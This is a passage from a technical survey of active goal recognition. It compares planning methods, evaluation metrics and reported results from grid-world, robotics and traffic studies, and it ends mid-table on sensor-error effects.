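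*Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (Thomas, Hutin and Buffet, 2021) tests how much looking ahead helps in three problems. In the first, an observer tracks a museum visitor and can switch on a camera in any of 16 rooms. In the second, a camera must find an object in one of four zones. Its photographs are right 80% of the time with a clean lens but only 55% with a dirty one, and cleaning the lens takes a step. In the third, an agent must work out where it is in a grid with a large striped region where many cells look alike. Scores are comparable only within a row, and higher is better.

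| Problem | Random actions | One step ahead | Three steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum cameras | −26.3 | −16.9 | −17.0 |
| Camera with a dirty lens | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Striped grid | 1.11 | 1.99 | 2.78 |

Looking further ahead doesn't help in the museum because every view is one action away. With a dirty lens, looking one step ahead is worse than acting at random, because cleaning the lens brings no information until the next photograph, so the observer always prefers to take another poor photograph now. A moving observer has the same difficulty whenever it must walk some distance before seeing anything new.

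### Tree search, node by node

Calculating the value exactly takes too long for all but small problems. In the grid world of Zhang and colleagues, the observer has four actions and up to 26 possible readings, one for each cell in its field of view and one for "not observed". This gives up to 104 branches per step, or about 117 million sequences over four steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones.

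The tree has two types of node. A decision node contains a joint belief and an observer state, and the observer chooses an action there. A chance node represents an action whose outcome is not yet known. Each simulation starts at the decision node for the current situation and goes through these steps:

1. At a decision node, the program picks an action using a rule called UCB1 and moves to the chance node for that action.
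2. At the chance node, it predicts how the actor will move. It then draws a goal, an actor state, an observer state and a reading at random from the predicted distribution.
3. It updates the joint belief with the simulated reading, which leads to another decision node. If this node is already in the tree, the program returns to step 1.
4. If the node is new, the program adds it to the tree and gives it the immediate reward for its belief, the sum of squares, as its starting value.
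5. It passes this value back up the path it followed. Each node averages the values of the nodes below it, and each decision node also adds its own immediate reward.

After 100 simulations, the observer takes the action with the highest estimated value. It gets a real reading, updates its belief and searches again.

The goal drawn in step 2 serves only to produce a realistic reading. The belief update in step 3 must not use it, because the real observer won't know the goal.

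UCB1 balances actions that have done well so far against those that the program has rarely tried. It picks the action with the highest value of

$$\bar V_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_a}}$$

where $\bar V_a$ is the action's average value so far, $N$ is the number of visits to the node, $N_a$ is the number of times the program has tried the action there, and $C$ sets how much to explore. Suppose that after 20 visits, turning left has an average of 0.60 from 15 tries and turning right has 0.55 from 5. With $C = 0.5$, their scores are 0.82 and 0.94, so the program tries turning right next.

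Many POMDP programs use a similar search called POMCP, but it doesn't work with belief-based rewards because it follows a single simulated state down the tree, which doesn't give a belief to score. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by computing the full joint belief at each node. Thomas and colleagues tested a similar search with exact beliefs and another that estimates each belief from a small group of particles carried down the tree. The particle version was usually slower, even though it avoids exact updates. With too few particles, the observer also appears more certain than it should be. If the true sum of squares is $R$, an estimate from $n$ independent, equally weighted particles averages $R + (1-R)/n$. With two equally likely goals, two particles give 0.75 on average instead of 0.5, and 50 give 0.51. Thomas and colleagues note that these inflated rewards can draw the search towards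 branches it has barely explored.

In tests, the particle version of tree search used 10,000 simulations per action. It did about as well as looking three steps ahead on the dirty-lens problem and somewhat better on the striped grid, where it scored 2.96. But it took 65 seconds for 40 actions on the dirty-lens problem, while the three-step method took less than a tenth of a second. On a navigation problem with many more possible states and readings, tree search scored higher than the three-step method and was faster, taking 36 seconds instead of 723.

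Zhang and colleagues ran only 100 simulations per move, so their search was shallow, with an average depth of eight steps in small grids and four in large ones. There are 256 possible sequences of four actions, so 100 simulations can't try them all. An observer that starts 10 cells from the actor and can see about five cells ahead needs roughly five moves before the actor could come into view. A four-step search will therefore find only small differences between the observer's options, mostly from the empty cells each could rule out. Zhang and colleagues suggest limiting how quickly each node gains new branches, so that more simulations continue down existing paths.

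### Heading for the actor's likeliest position

A much simpler rule is to approach the actor. In Zhang and colleagues' Belief-Greedy method, the observer sums its joint belief over all goals to get the probability that the actor is at each position. It then takes the action that brings it closest to the most likely position. If it arrives and the actor isn't there, it updates its belief and heads for the new most likely position.

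This rule doesn't use the goals to choose a move. It works in the grid world because the observer can follow the actor after finding it, and every step the actor takes in view is evidence about its goal. The rule needs no search, and it gives the observer a direction even when the actor is far beyond the reach of a four-step search. It did better than tree search in most of the harder settings.

The greedy observer does badly when the actor is most likely to be somewhere uninformative. Suppose the actor in the fork example stays at the fork with probability 0.6, and still prefers its own branch by seven to one when it leaves. The greedy observer will watch the fork, for an expected reward of 0.5, when watching either branch would give 0.54. Similarly, in a building where everyone spends most of their time in a shared lobby, the observer would do better to watch the corridors that lead out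 of the lobby.

### Learning a policy in advance

The observer can learn in simulation which moves tend to work, instead of searching before every move. Zhang, Huang and colleagues train a neural network to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. The network takes in a belief map, a small image that summarises the observer's current belief about the actor's location and goal, and outputs the observer's next action. The map omits the visual details of the scene, which Zhang, Huang and colleagues say helps the network cope with new layouts.

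The reward encourages the observer to keep the actor in view and to lower the entropy of the goal belief. The overview diagram also includes a term for recognising the goal correctly, which can be computed because the simulator has access to the true goal, even though the observer doesn't. This term is also useful when the actor model is wrong, because it penalises confident mistakes, whereas the sum of squares rewards confidence whether or not it is justified.

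Such a map has to preserve the connection between place and goal, for example by having a separate image layer for each goal.

Shen and How had already trained a network that took a belief about intent as its input. Their observer guards a checkpoint and has to decide whether an approaching stranger is hostile. It can give a hand signal, use a loudspeaker or set off a flare, and the stranger then either stops or keeps coming. The observer therefore gathers evidence by provoking reactions, which the keyhole assumption rules out. Since a hostile stranger might learn to exploit a predictable observer, the training also rewards the observer for varying its actions.

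A policy can also be trained to reduce the observer's uncertainty at the end of an episode, instead of to raise its confidence at every step. Shi, Han and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Active Perception with Initial-State Uncertainty*, using a grid with three types of robot, each with its own start and goal. The observer can query one of five sensors at a time, and a sensor misses a robot within its range 10% of the time. The policy chooses a sensor based on the last two observations. Each round of training simulates 2,000 ten-step episodes and makes the choices that led to lower final uncertainty more likely. After 2,000 rounds, which would take nearly four hours at the reported speed, uncertainty about the robot's type fell from 1.36 bits at the start of an episode to about 0.22 at the end. In example runs, the observer gave the true type a final probability of 0.94, 0.96 or 1.00, depending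 on the type. The best of a set of random policies gave 0.93, 0.45 and 0.81.

Shi and colleagues prove that no reward based only on the current belief can add up to the negative of the final entropy. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be either of two types, and the first reading reveals which. The reward for that reading must be 1, because it removes one bit of uncertainty. The next reading changes nothing, so its reward must be 0, even though the belief is the same after both readings. Rewarding the reduction in entropy at each step avoids this problem because, without discounting, the reductions add up to the total. Thomas and colleagues use a reward of this kind in several of their tests. A designer who wants early recognition may still prefer to reward the belief at every step, because an observer that is certain from step 2 then scores higher than one that becomes certain at step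 9, although both end with the same entropy.

### When the observer has other work to do

In Amato and Baisero's 2019 formulation, looking at the actor takes time away from the observer's own task. The observer earns a reward for acting correctly on its guess, not for the belief itself, so information is worth only what it adds to later rewards.

In the corridor example, an actor walks to one of 21 doors and waits for the observer to open it remotely. At each step the observer can work and earn 10 points, look at the actor and lose 2, or try to open a door. Opening the right door when the actor is there earns 100 points, and a mistake loses 100. Looking leaves the observer 12 points worse off than working, because it also gives up the 10 points from that step.

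Amato and Baisero computed a policy with SARSOP, a program that solves POMDPs in advance, and averaged its total reward over 1,000 simulated episodes. They compared it with a policy that sees the actor without having to do anything to observe it, one that never tries to help the actor, and one that never works.

| Observer | Corridor | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the actor for free | 223.1 | 104.6 |
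| Balances looking and working | 205.3 | 102.8 |
| Ignores the actor | 157.1 | 72.5 |
| Does no work | 68.1 | 53.3 |

In the corridor, the balancing observer works first, because an early look reveals little. For example, if the actor started in the middle and is now two doors to the right, nine doors are still possible. After several steps, the observer looks. If the actor has stopped at a door, the observer opens it. If not, the observer goes back to work and checks again later.

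In the map example, the two agents share a room, and the observer can see the actor only from suitable positions. The actor visits four stations and needs help at the last. The observer works until the actor is probably nearing that station, then goes to find the actor. The observer scores less than 2 points below what it would with free observations, so constant watching would hardly have helped.

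The map example has 6,084 states, and SARSOP could not solve versions with more than about 6,000. The 20-by-20 grid of Zhang and colleagues has up to 7.7 million combinations of actor state, goal and observer state. Amato and Baisero suggested online tree search and greedy methods based on entropy for larger problems.

*Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants* (Saborío, Vinci and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a robot assistant. A person assembles one of two types of insect hotel, and the robot has to fetch missing parts without being told which type it is. Fixed overhead cameras monitor the parts, and a POMDP planner decides when to gather more observations and when to fetch a part. The robot loses 0.5 points for each perception action and 10 for bringing a part when it has too little information, and gains 2 for bringing one under ideal conditions.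 In one scenario, the robot first brought a yellow part, which both types need. After more observations, it brought a dark green part, which only one type needs, and left the black part for the other type in storage.

The robot completed this scenario in all 20 simulated runs, but slowly: a run took 344 seconds on average, and the person spent 227 of them waiting for parts. The robot can also tell only which parts the person has already used, not what the person is doing now. If all the parts that distinguish the two types are missing, it brings one and sees whether the person uses it, so it recognises the goal by changing what the person can do.

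### Eliminating goals with planned tests

In Shvo and McIlraith's method, the observer keeps a list of possible goals and plans tests that could remove some of them. Each test checks a landmark, a fact that must be true at some point in every plan for a particular goal. The method gives priority to landmarks that few goals share, and uses no probabilities to choose where to look. An automated planner then finds a sequence of actions that would let the observer check one of these landmarks, such as flying a drone to a certain place and looking. After the test, a standard goal recogniser updates the list.

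In their example, a terrorist is leaving a city by plane, train or bus. The library is on the way to the airport but not on any shortest route to the stations. If a drone sees the terrorist there, the airport is the only possible goal. If it sees nobody, it usually can't rule out any goal, because the terrorist may arrive later. A joint belief over the terrorist's state and goal would treat the empty view as weak evidence against the airport.

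Shvo and McIlraith tested the method on 15 problems in each of seven domains, including computer intrusion, package delivery and movement through a grid with locked doors. They measured what percentage of the actor's behaviour remained when the recogniser settled on the right goal. Adding tests raised this figure from 40.2% to 51.7% in the grid. Across domains, the gain ranged from 5.5 percentage points in the terrorist domain to 21.8 in one about moving containers. When they cut off the regular observations in three domains, the passive observer made no further progress, while the active one eventually identified the goal.

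These results favour the active observer in two ways. First, it received the same regular observations as the passive one plus the results of its tests, and the time the tests took wasn't counted. Second, the actors followed optimal plans and the observations contained no errors, so the recogniser never wrongly eliminated the true goal. With a real actor, a single detour past the library could lead it to rule out that goal.

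In the worst case, the time needed to find a plan may also grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. In the experiments, each plan tested only one landmark and took less than three seconds. The program also had to forbid actions that could interfere with the actor's plans, because otherwise the planner sometimes "eliminated" a goal by making it impossible.

### Which method suits which problem

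The best choice depends mainly on how far the observer must travel for a useful view and how much time it has to decide.

| Method | Where it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward, one step ahead | Choosing between fixed cameras | No guidance if useful views are several moves away |
| Tree search | A moving observer with a good simulator and time to compute | Too shallow if the actor is far away |
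| Heading for the likeliest position | Finding an actor and then following it | Ignores whether a view would separate the goals |
| Learned policy | Many similar tasks and little time per decision | Needs training, and may fail in unfamiliar surroundings |
| Solving the POMDP in advance | Small problems where looking competes with other work | Stopped coping at about 6,000 states in one study |
| Planned tests | Reliable observations and actors that follow efficient plans | Can't weigh weak or mistaken evidence |

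The observer can also switch methods during a task. It could head for the actor's most likely position while the actor is far away, then use tree search once the actor is within a few moves to choose the views that best distinguish between the actor's remaining possible goals. Both methods use the same joint belief, so switching doesn't require changing the belief update.

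## Measuring whether the belief is early, right and well calibrated

Researchers comparing methods have to reduce each trial's changing goal belief to a few numbers, and no single number is enough. One observer may name the right goal every time, but only as the actor reaches it. Another may recognise most goals early but be almost certain of a wrong goal in the remaining trials.

### Convergence, success rate and final probability

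The main measure that Zhang and colleagues use is convergence, which depends on how early the observer settles on the true goal. Suppose the actor reaches its goal at step $T$, and $\tau$ is the first step from which the belief in the true goal stays at or above a threshold $\theta$ until the end. Then

$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{T-\tau}{T}$$

and the score is zero if the belief never settles. If the actor takes 20 steps and the belief stays above the threshold from step 12, convergence is (20 − 12)/20 = 0.4. It would still be 0.4 if the belief had also been above the threshold from step 4 to step 10 and then dipped at step 11. An observer that settles only at the last step scores zero, the same as one that never finds out.

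Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5. With three goals, an observer that gives the true goal 0.45 and the others 0.30 and 0.25 ranks the true goal first but gets no credit. An older version of the measure, from Vered and Kaminka's *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* (2017), would give it credit, because it counts the observations remaining when the true goal takes first place for good, whatever its probability. In *Online Goal Recognition as Reasoning over Landmarks* (2018), Vered, Pereira and colleagues reported this measure, convergence, alongside how often the true goal ranked first. For one of their methods, on problems about robots moving containers, the true goal ranked first 43.1% of the time but convergence was only 33.5%, because the method often put the true goal first and then dropped it.

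Convergence also depends heavily on the test problems. In Vered and Kaminka's experiments, a method that discards unlikely goals had a convergence of 42.2% with scattered goals, but only 23.2% after they added nine goals close to the existing ones. A convergence of 40% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of goals and how close together they were.

Zhang and colleagues' other two measures use only the belief at the last step. The success rate is the share of trials in which the final belief in the true goal is above 0.5, and the final probability is the average of that belief. If four trials end with the true goal at 0.95, 0.90, 0.55 and 0.20, the success rate is 0.75 and the final probability is 0.65. The actor has reached its goal by the last step, so both measures can be high even if the observer recognised the goal too late to act on it.

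A failed trial has a convergence of zero, so dividing average convergence by the success rate gives the average among successful trials. For example, if an observer has an average convergence of 0.22 and a success rate of 0.60, then in its successful trials it settled with an average of about 37% of the actor's journey still to go.

### Measuring confidence in the wrong goal

None of these measures distinguishes well between an observer that is unsure and one that is confidently wrong. The Brier score does, because it compares the whole belief with the truth. Anschel and Keren define it as

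$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{g}\big(b_t(g) - y_g\big)^2$$

where $y_g$ is 1 for the true goal and 0 for the others. Lower is better, and the range is 0 to 2. If an observer gives three goals 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its score for that step is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14 if the first is the true goal, and 1.34 if the third is. Spreading the belief equally over three goals scores 0.67 whichever is true. Some papers score only a single probability, which gives a range of 0 to 1, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable.

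The Brier score has a simple connection with the reward that the observer maximises when it chooses where to look. According to the observer's own belief, its expected Brier score at a given step is

$$1 - \sum_g b_t(g)^2$$

which is 1 minus that reward. For the belief above, the expected score is 0.46. If the observer often holds beliefs like this and its actual scores average 0.9, it is overconfident, and its planner has been pursuing a reward that it wasn't really getting.

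An average can hide rare but serious errors, so Anschel and Keren add two measures. The first pools the beliefs from every step of every trial, takes the tenth that give the true goal the lowest probability, and averages those probabilities. If there are 20 beliefs and the worst two give the true goal probabilities of 0.02 and 0.10, the result is 0.06. The second is the share of the pooled beliefs that are confidently wrong, which they define as giving a wrong goal a probability of at least 0.92.

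An observer that never learns anything can do well on both measures. If there are four goals and it always assigns each a probability of 0.25, its worst tenth averages 0.25 and it is never confidently wrong. These measures are therefore useful only alongside one that rewards finding the goal.

### Calibration

*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) calls a model well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. When a well-calibrated observer gives a goal a probability of 0.8, that goal is the true one about 80% of the time. The paper's task is predicting whether a driver is about to change lanes, where an overconfident prediction can make nearby cars plan too boldly.

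The usual summary is the expected calibration error. *Generative Bayesian Filtering for State Estimation* (2026) computes it by sorting predictions into groups according to the probability of the favourite:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\,\big|$$

Group $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $N$ predictions, $\mathrm{conf}_m$ is their average confidence, and $\mathrm{acc}_m$ is the share that were right. Suppose an observer makes 60 predictions with confidence 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 with confidence 0.6, of which 24 are right. The first group's accuracy is 0.75, which is 0.15 below its confidence, and the second group's accuracy equals its confidence, so the calibration error is (60/100) × 0.15 = 0.09.

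It is better to publish the results for each group of predictions as well as the total error, because a large error in a small group barely changes the total. *ICMAPE* (2026), which studies agents that explore to identify something hidden, pools predictions from all the steps of 10,000 trials. In the group between 0.7 and 0.8, the average probability was 0.76 and the predictions were right 74% of the time. The total error was 0.0065, but more than half of the 134,705 predictions were in the lowest group, with probabilities below 0.1. Only 6% were in the highest group, where mistakes would probably matter most. The published groups show that the probabilities there were not too high by 0.1, an error that would have raised the total by only about 0.006.

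An observer can have a low calibration error without having learned anything. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a predictor can get a perfect calibration score by always giving the average success rate. In goal recognition, if three goals are equally common, an observer that always gives each a probability of one third is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is still 0.67, where 0 is perfect, because it never distinguishes between the goals.

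Pooling all the steps can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose that beliefs of 0.8 are right 70% of the time early in a journey and 90% of the time near the end. If there are equally many of each, they are right 80% of the time overall and the observer looks perfectly calibrated, even though it is overconfident early in the journey, when an answer would be most useful. The steps of one trial are also not independent. Fifty trials of 20 steps each produce 1,000 beliefs, but if an observer gets the wrong idea at step 5 of a trial and keeps it, the remaining 15 beliefs repeat that mistake.

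Researchers in goal recognition rarely report calibration. For example, *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) reports accuracy, the number of goals in the output, precision and computing time. Neither of the two grid-world studies below reports calibration or a Brier score, so their results show how early and how often the observer recognised the goal, but not whether its probabilities are reliable.

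### The 2025 grid-world test

Zhang and colleagues tested four observers in six settings, with easy, normal and hard versions on both a small grid of 10 by 10 cells and a large one of 20 by 20. The observer started 3 cells from the actor in the easy settings and 5 in the normal ones. In the hard settings, the distance was 7 cells on the small grid and 10 on the large one. For each setting they generated ten obstacle layouts with five tasks each, for a total of 50 trials. Each task had three randomly chosen candidate goals, one of them the true goal.

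Because the actor followed a hidden cost map and the observer assumed an epsilon-greedy actor, the actor model was somewhat wrong in every trial.

Two of the observers used the joint belief. The greedy one headed for the actor's most likely position, and the other chose its moves by tree search. The remaining two used a passive recognition rule. One moved at random, and the other searched for the actor and then followed it. Each table cell gives convergence, success rate and final probability, in that order.

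| Grid and starting distance | Random movement | Search-and-follow | Greedy | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 3 cells | 0.12 / 0.24 / 0.51 | 0.26 / 0.66 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.82 / 0.87 | 0.39 / 0.82 / 0.86 |
| Small, 5 cells | 0.03 / 0.12 / 0.42 | 0.14 / 0.46 / 0.62 | 0.27 / 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.22 / 0.70 / 0.76 |
| Small, 7 cells | 0.03 / 0.18 / 0.44 | 0.09 / 0.34 / 0.53 | 0.24 / 0.68 / 0.78 | 0.21 / 0.66 / 0.76 |
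| Large, 3 cells | 0.21 / 0.28 / 0.52 | 0.31 / 0.54 / 0.70 | 0.45 / 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.51 / 0.86 / 0.90 |
| Large, 5 cells | 0.09 / 0.16 / 0.43 | 0.12 / 0.24 / 0.49 | 0.31 / 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.30 / 0.60 / 0.72 |
| Large, 10 cells | 0.06 / 0.12 / 0.40 | 0.08 / 0.16 / 0.43 | 0.22 / 0.60 / 0.69 | 0.12 / 0.30 / 0.54 |

The two observers with a joint belief, greedy and tree search, did better than search-and-follow and random movement in every setting. The greedy observer's success rate was higher than search-and-follow's by 0.16 at 3 cells on the small grid and by 0.44 at 10 cells on the large one. Tree search's lead over search-and-follow was about the same in both settings, at 0.16 and 0.14. In the hard setting on the large grid, the success rate was 0.60 for the greedy observer, 0.30 for tree search, 0.16 for search-and-follow and 0.12 for random movement.

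In the large, hard setting, tree search succeeded half as often as the greedy observer. In the other five settings, tree search succeeded in 182 of 250 trials and the greedy observer in 188. Zhang and colleagues' abstract describes tree search as performing comparably to the greedy observer, which is fair only for those five settings.

The likely reason is the shallow search. On large grids it looked only about four steps ahead, so it rarely reached a future in which an actor ten cells away came into view.

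The final probabilities support this explanation. In the large, hard setting, tree search failed in 70% of trials, and its final belief in the true goal averaged 0.54 across all trials. Even if that belief reached 1 in every successful trial, it must have averaged at least 0.34 in the failed ones, which is about what an observer would have if it had learned nothing about three equally likely goals. The failures seem to come mostly from not finding useful evidence, rather than from high confidence in a wrong goal.

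But search depth may not be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues also gave the tree search the same reward as the greedy observer, based on the distance to the actor's most likely position, and it still did worse than the greedy observer. This reward improves with the first step in the right direction, so even a shallow search should be able to use it. With only 100 simulations per move, random variation in the estimated values may have hidden the small benefit of a single step.

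When tree search succeeded, it converged about as early as the greedy observer, with an average convergence of 0.40 (0.12/0.30) compared with 0.37. This comparison is rough because the two observers may have succeeded in different trials, and tree search may have succeeded only in the easier ones.

### How much 50 trials can show

If the true success rate is $p$, the standard error of the measured rate over $n$ independent trials is

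$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a success rate of 0.60 in 50 trials, the standard error is 0.07. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars, 1.96 standard errors on each side, are too narrow for small tests. In their simulations with 100 test items, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. In the large, hard setting, the Wilson interval is 0.46 to 0.72 for the greedy observer and 0.19 to 0.44 for tree search.

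The difference between these two observers is therefore probably real. Most of the other differences between them could easily be due to chance. On the large grid at a distance of 3 cells, tree search led 0.86 to 0.80, a difference of three trials out of 50. In the hardest setting, search-and-follow beat random movement by two trials.

The trials are also not fully independent, because five trials used each layout. A layout with long walls might make all five hard. If results within a layout have a correlation of 0.2, the 50 trials contain about as much information as 28 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.07 to 0.09. Bowyer and colleagues found that ignoring such groups makes error bars too narrow, and that the standard correction is also unreliable in small tests. More layouts with fewer trials each would have given more information for the same total number of trials.

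If both observers ran on the same tasks, the researcher could compare them trial by trial and count the tasks on which only one succeeded. This would remove the effect of task difficulty that both observers shared, but it requires the individual results, not just the averages.

### The same observations under two update rules

In the main comparison, the greedy observer and search-and-follow differ both in how they move and in how they infer the goal, so the gap between 0.60 and 0.16 doesn't show how much each difference contributed. Zhang and colleagues therefore recorded each of the four observers' observations and applied both the joint belief update and the passive rule to every recording. The joint belief had higher convergence than the passive rule in all six settings, whichever observer had gathered the observations.

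The joint belief also did better on recordings from the observer that moved at random, which is good evidence that the update itself helps. The recordings from the greedy and tree-search observers might have been biased towards the joint belief, since those observers used it to choose where to look.

The test doesn't show which part of the joint belief is responsible for the improvement. The passive rule uses only sightings, whereas the joint belief treats an empty view as evidence too. The two rules also make different assumptions about how actors behave. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to using empty views, which is plausible when the actor is usually out of sight, but they didn't test this separately.

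Two further versions would separate the effects. One would keep the joint belief but skip the correction whenever the observer doesn't see the actor. If it did no better than the passive rule, negative evidence would explain the advantage. The other would use empty views but keep separate beliefs about place and goal, which would show whether the connection between place and goal matters as much in practice as in the fork example.

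### The 2026 follow-up

Zhang, Huang and colleagues ran a larger test with 1,535 trials, using grids of 10, 12 and 15 cells per side and four types of actor behaviour. They compared an observer with hand-written rules, two versions that used the vision-language model to predict the actor's moves, and an observer whose movement policy came from reinforcement learning. One version accepted every prediction when the actor was visible, and the other accepted only confident ones. The table gives average convergence as a percentage.

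| Grid side and starting distance | Hand-written rules | Learned actor model, unfiltered | Learned actor model, confident predictions only | Learned observer policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 3 cells | 38 | 28 | 37 | 38 |
| 10, 5 cells | 29 | 25 | 31 | 30 |
| 10, 7 cells | 24 | 20 | 23 | 20 |
| 12, 3 cells | 37 | 31 | 40 | 33 |
| 12, 5 cells | 33 | 32 | 33 | 37 |
| 12, 7 cells | 25 | 24 | 25 | 27 |
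| 15, 3 cells | 37 | 33 | 39 | 38 |
| 15, 5 cells | 27 | 26 | 26 | 30 |
| 15, 7 cells | 19 | 18 | 19 | 23 |

The unfiltered network did worse than the hand-written rules in all nine settings. The largest loss was on the smallest grid at a distance of 3 cells, where convergence fell from 38% to 28%. Using only the network's confident predictions brought it back to 37%. The losses were generally larger at short distances, probably because the observer uses the network only when it can see the actor, and an actor that starts nearby is in view more often. A bad prediction can also affect later steps, because the observer carries the resulting belief forward.

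With the confidence requirement, the learned actor model did better than the hand-written rules in three settings, worse in three and the same in three. It averaged 30.3% over the nine settings, compared with 29.9% for the rules. The requirement prevented the damage, but there is little sign that the network added anything useful. This is somewhat surprising, since the researchers trained it on trajectories from the same kinds of actor as in the test.

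The learned observer policy averaged 30.7%. It did 3 or 4 points better than the rules in six settings, including distances of 5 and 7 cells on the largest grid and 5 cells on the middle grid. But it did 4 points worse at 7 cells on the smallest grid and at 3 cells on the middle grid.

Each setting had about 170 trials on average. If convergence has a standard deviation of 0.3 across trials, a reasonable guess for a score between 0 and 1 with many zeros, each figure has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The difference between two figures has a standard error of about 3.3 points if their errors are independent. The 10-point loss is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the learned policy's gains and losses could be. The paper reports only convergence, so we can't tell whether the unfiltered network made the observer slower to decide or more often confident in the wrong goal.

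### Confident mistakes about pedestrians and vehicles

Anschel and Keren's comparison of WoRD with five other methods is the most informative about confidence. It does not test how methods use empty views or choose where to look. The real recordings come from four intersections and three roundabouts, and the researchers tested each method only at locations left out of its training data.

The next table gives the results for pedestrians. The classifier is a neural network trained to predict the goal directly. The Reverse Diffuser uses the same learned model of paths as WoRD, but it starts each update from noise and uses the observations only to weight the finished paths.

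| Method | Right goal first (% of steps) | Brier score | True goal in worst tenth | Confident wrong beliefs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and heading | 27.4 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 50.1 |
| Kalman filter per goal | 31.4 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 47.8 |
| Particle filter | 54.2 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 28.6 |
| Classifier | 57.1 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 51.2 |
| Reverse Diffuser | 58.6 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 24.4 |
| WoRD | 65.7 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 17.0 |

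Comparing the classifier with the particle filter shows why accuracy isn't enough. The classifier ranked the right goal first slightly more often than the particle filter, but its rate of confident wrong beliefs was 51.2%, compared with 28.6% for the particle filter and 17.0% for WoRD. Anschel and Keren attribute this to the classifier's training, which rewards a network for putting all its probability on the recorded goal even when the path so far fits several goals.

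At roundabouts, cars bound for different exits follow the same arc until they turn off, so a good observer should stay uncertain for most of the journey. The rates there were 48.4% for the classifier, 24.7% for the particle filter and 14.1% for WoRD.

Committing quickly to a goal hurts accuracy much less when paths separate early. In the simplest simulation, with three goals and one obstacle, the classifier ranked the right goal first at 88.4% of steps and WoRD at 84.6%. In a simulation with four goals and several forks, WoRD was ahead, 78.2% to 67.8%. WoRD's lead in accuracy over the Reverse Diffuser on real pedestrians is less certain, because each result has a margin of error of about 5 points.

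The published rates of confident wrong beliefs don't fit their definition as a share of all beliefs. If WoRD had assigned a wrong goal a probability of at least 0.92 in 17.0% of all its beliefs about pedestrians, the true goal would have had at most 0.08 in those beliefs. The average probability of the true goal in the worst tenth of its beliefs would then be 0.08 or less, not 0.26. The classifier's rate of 51.2% is also impossible under that definition if its most probable goal was wrong at only 42.9% of steps. The numbers would be compatible if the rates were shares of confident beliefs only, with 17.0% of WoRD's confident beliefs being wrong. The ranking of the methods would still hold, but confident mistakes would make up a smaller share of each method's beliefs than the definition implies.

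On either reading, the rates can serve as a partial test of calibration. When a well-calibrated observer gives a goal a probability of at least 0.92, that goal should be wrong at most 8% of the time. WoRD meets this limit in the simplest simulation, with a rate of 4.6%. Anschel and Keren call its beliefs calibrated, but its rate is about twice the limit on recordings of real pedestrians and well above it on recordings of vehicles. It is still the least overconfident of the six methods on these recordings.

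## When the model is wrong, and how that shows

A researcher needs to know the agent's true goal to compute a Brier score or a calibration error. A deployed observer doesn't know the goal, but it can still test its model by checking at every step how well the model predicted the next reading.

### Checking predictions against readings

The denominator of the correction step is the probability that the observer gave to the reading before it arrived:

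$$c_t = \sum_{s,g} P(o_t \mid s, u_t)\;\bar{j}_t(s, g)$$

The quantity $c_t$ can also be used to check the whole model, which the goal belief can't do. A reading with probability 0.6 under green and 0.2 under purple triples the odds on green, and so does one with probabilities 0.006 and 0.002, although neither goal explains the second reading. Dividing by $c_t$ removes this difference, so the observer should record $c_t$ before dividing.

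A single low value isn't a fault. If the actor could be in any of 20 visible cells, even a perfect model gives an exact sighting a probability of about 0.05. The observer can allow for this by comparing how surprising each reading was with how surprising it expected the reading to be:

$$D_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \big(-\log_2 c_k - H_k\big)$$

Here $H_k$ is the entropy of the predicted distribution over readings at step $k$. If the model is right, $D_t$ fluctuates but averages zero. A run of unexpectedly low values pushes it steadily upwards.

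The observer can set an alarm level by running a simple rival model on the same readings and dividing the product of the rival's predicted probabilities for those readings by the product of its own. If the observer's model is right, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the observer watches.

### Sensor errors

Suppose the sensor in the fork example detects an actor in the watched place with probability 0.5, but the observer assumes 0.8. After no detection on the left, the observer gives goal R a probability of 0.673, when 0.588 is correct. Underestimating the false alarm rate similarly makes the observer overconfident after a detection. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) gives the example of a failed sensor that produces spurious readings. If the detection rate is 0.8 but false alarms occur 30% of the time instead of the assumed 5%, a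 detection on the left should raise the probability of goal L to 0.65, not 0.821.

An overestimated detection rate makes the readings here less surprising than they should be, rather than producing a run of low values. The observer predicts silence on the left with probability 0.65 and gets it 77% of the time, so the average surprise is 0.83 bits instead of 0.93. The observer therefore has to watch for $D_t$ drifting down as well as up. This test is slow. In 100 first looks, the observer would expect 35 detections, with a standard error of about 5, and get about 23. A designer can usually measure the rates sooner by putting a test actor in known positions and counting detections.

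A blocked camera does more damage because it causes the same error at every step. In the next table, a leaf covers the lens, so the sensor detects nothing wherever it points. The observer doesn't know this and watches the left branch four times, then the right three times.

| Look | Place watched | Predicted probability of silence | Goal R after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left branch | 0.65 | 0.67 |
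| 2 | Left branch | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Left branch | 0.88 | 0.85 |
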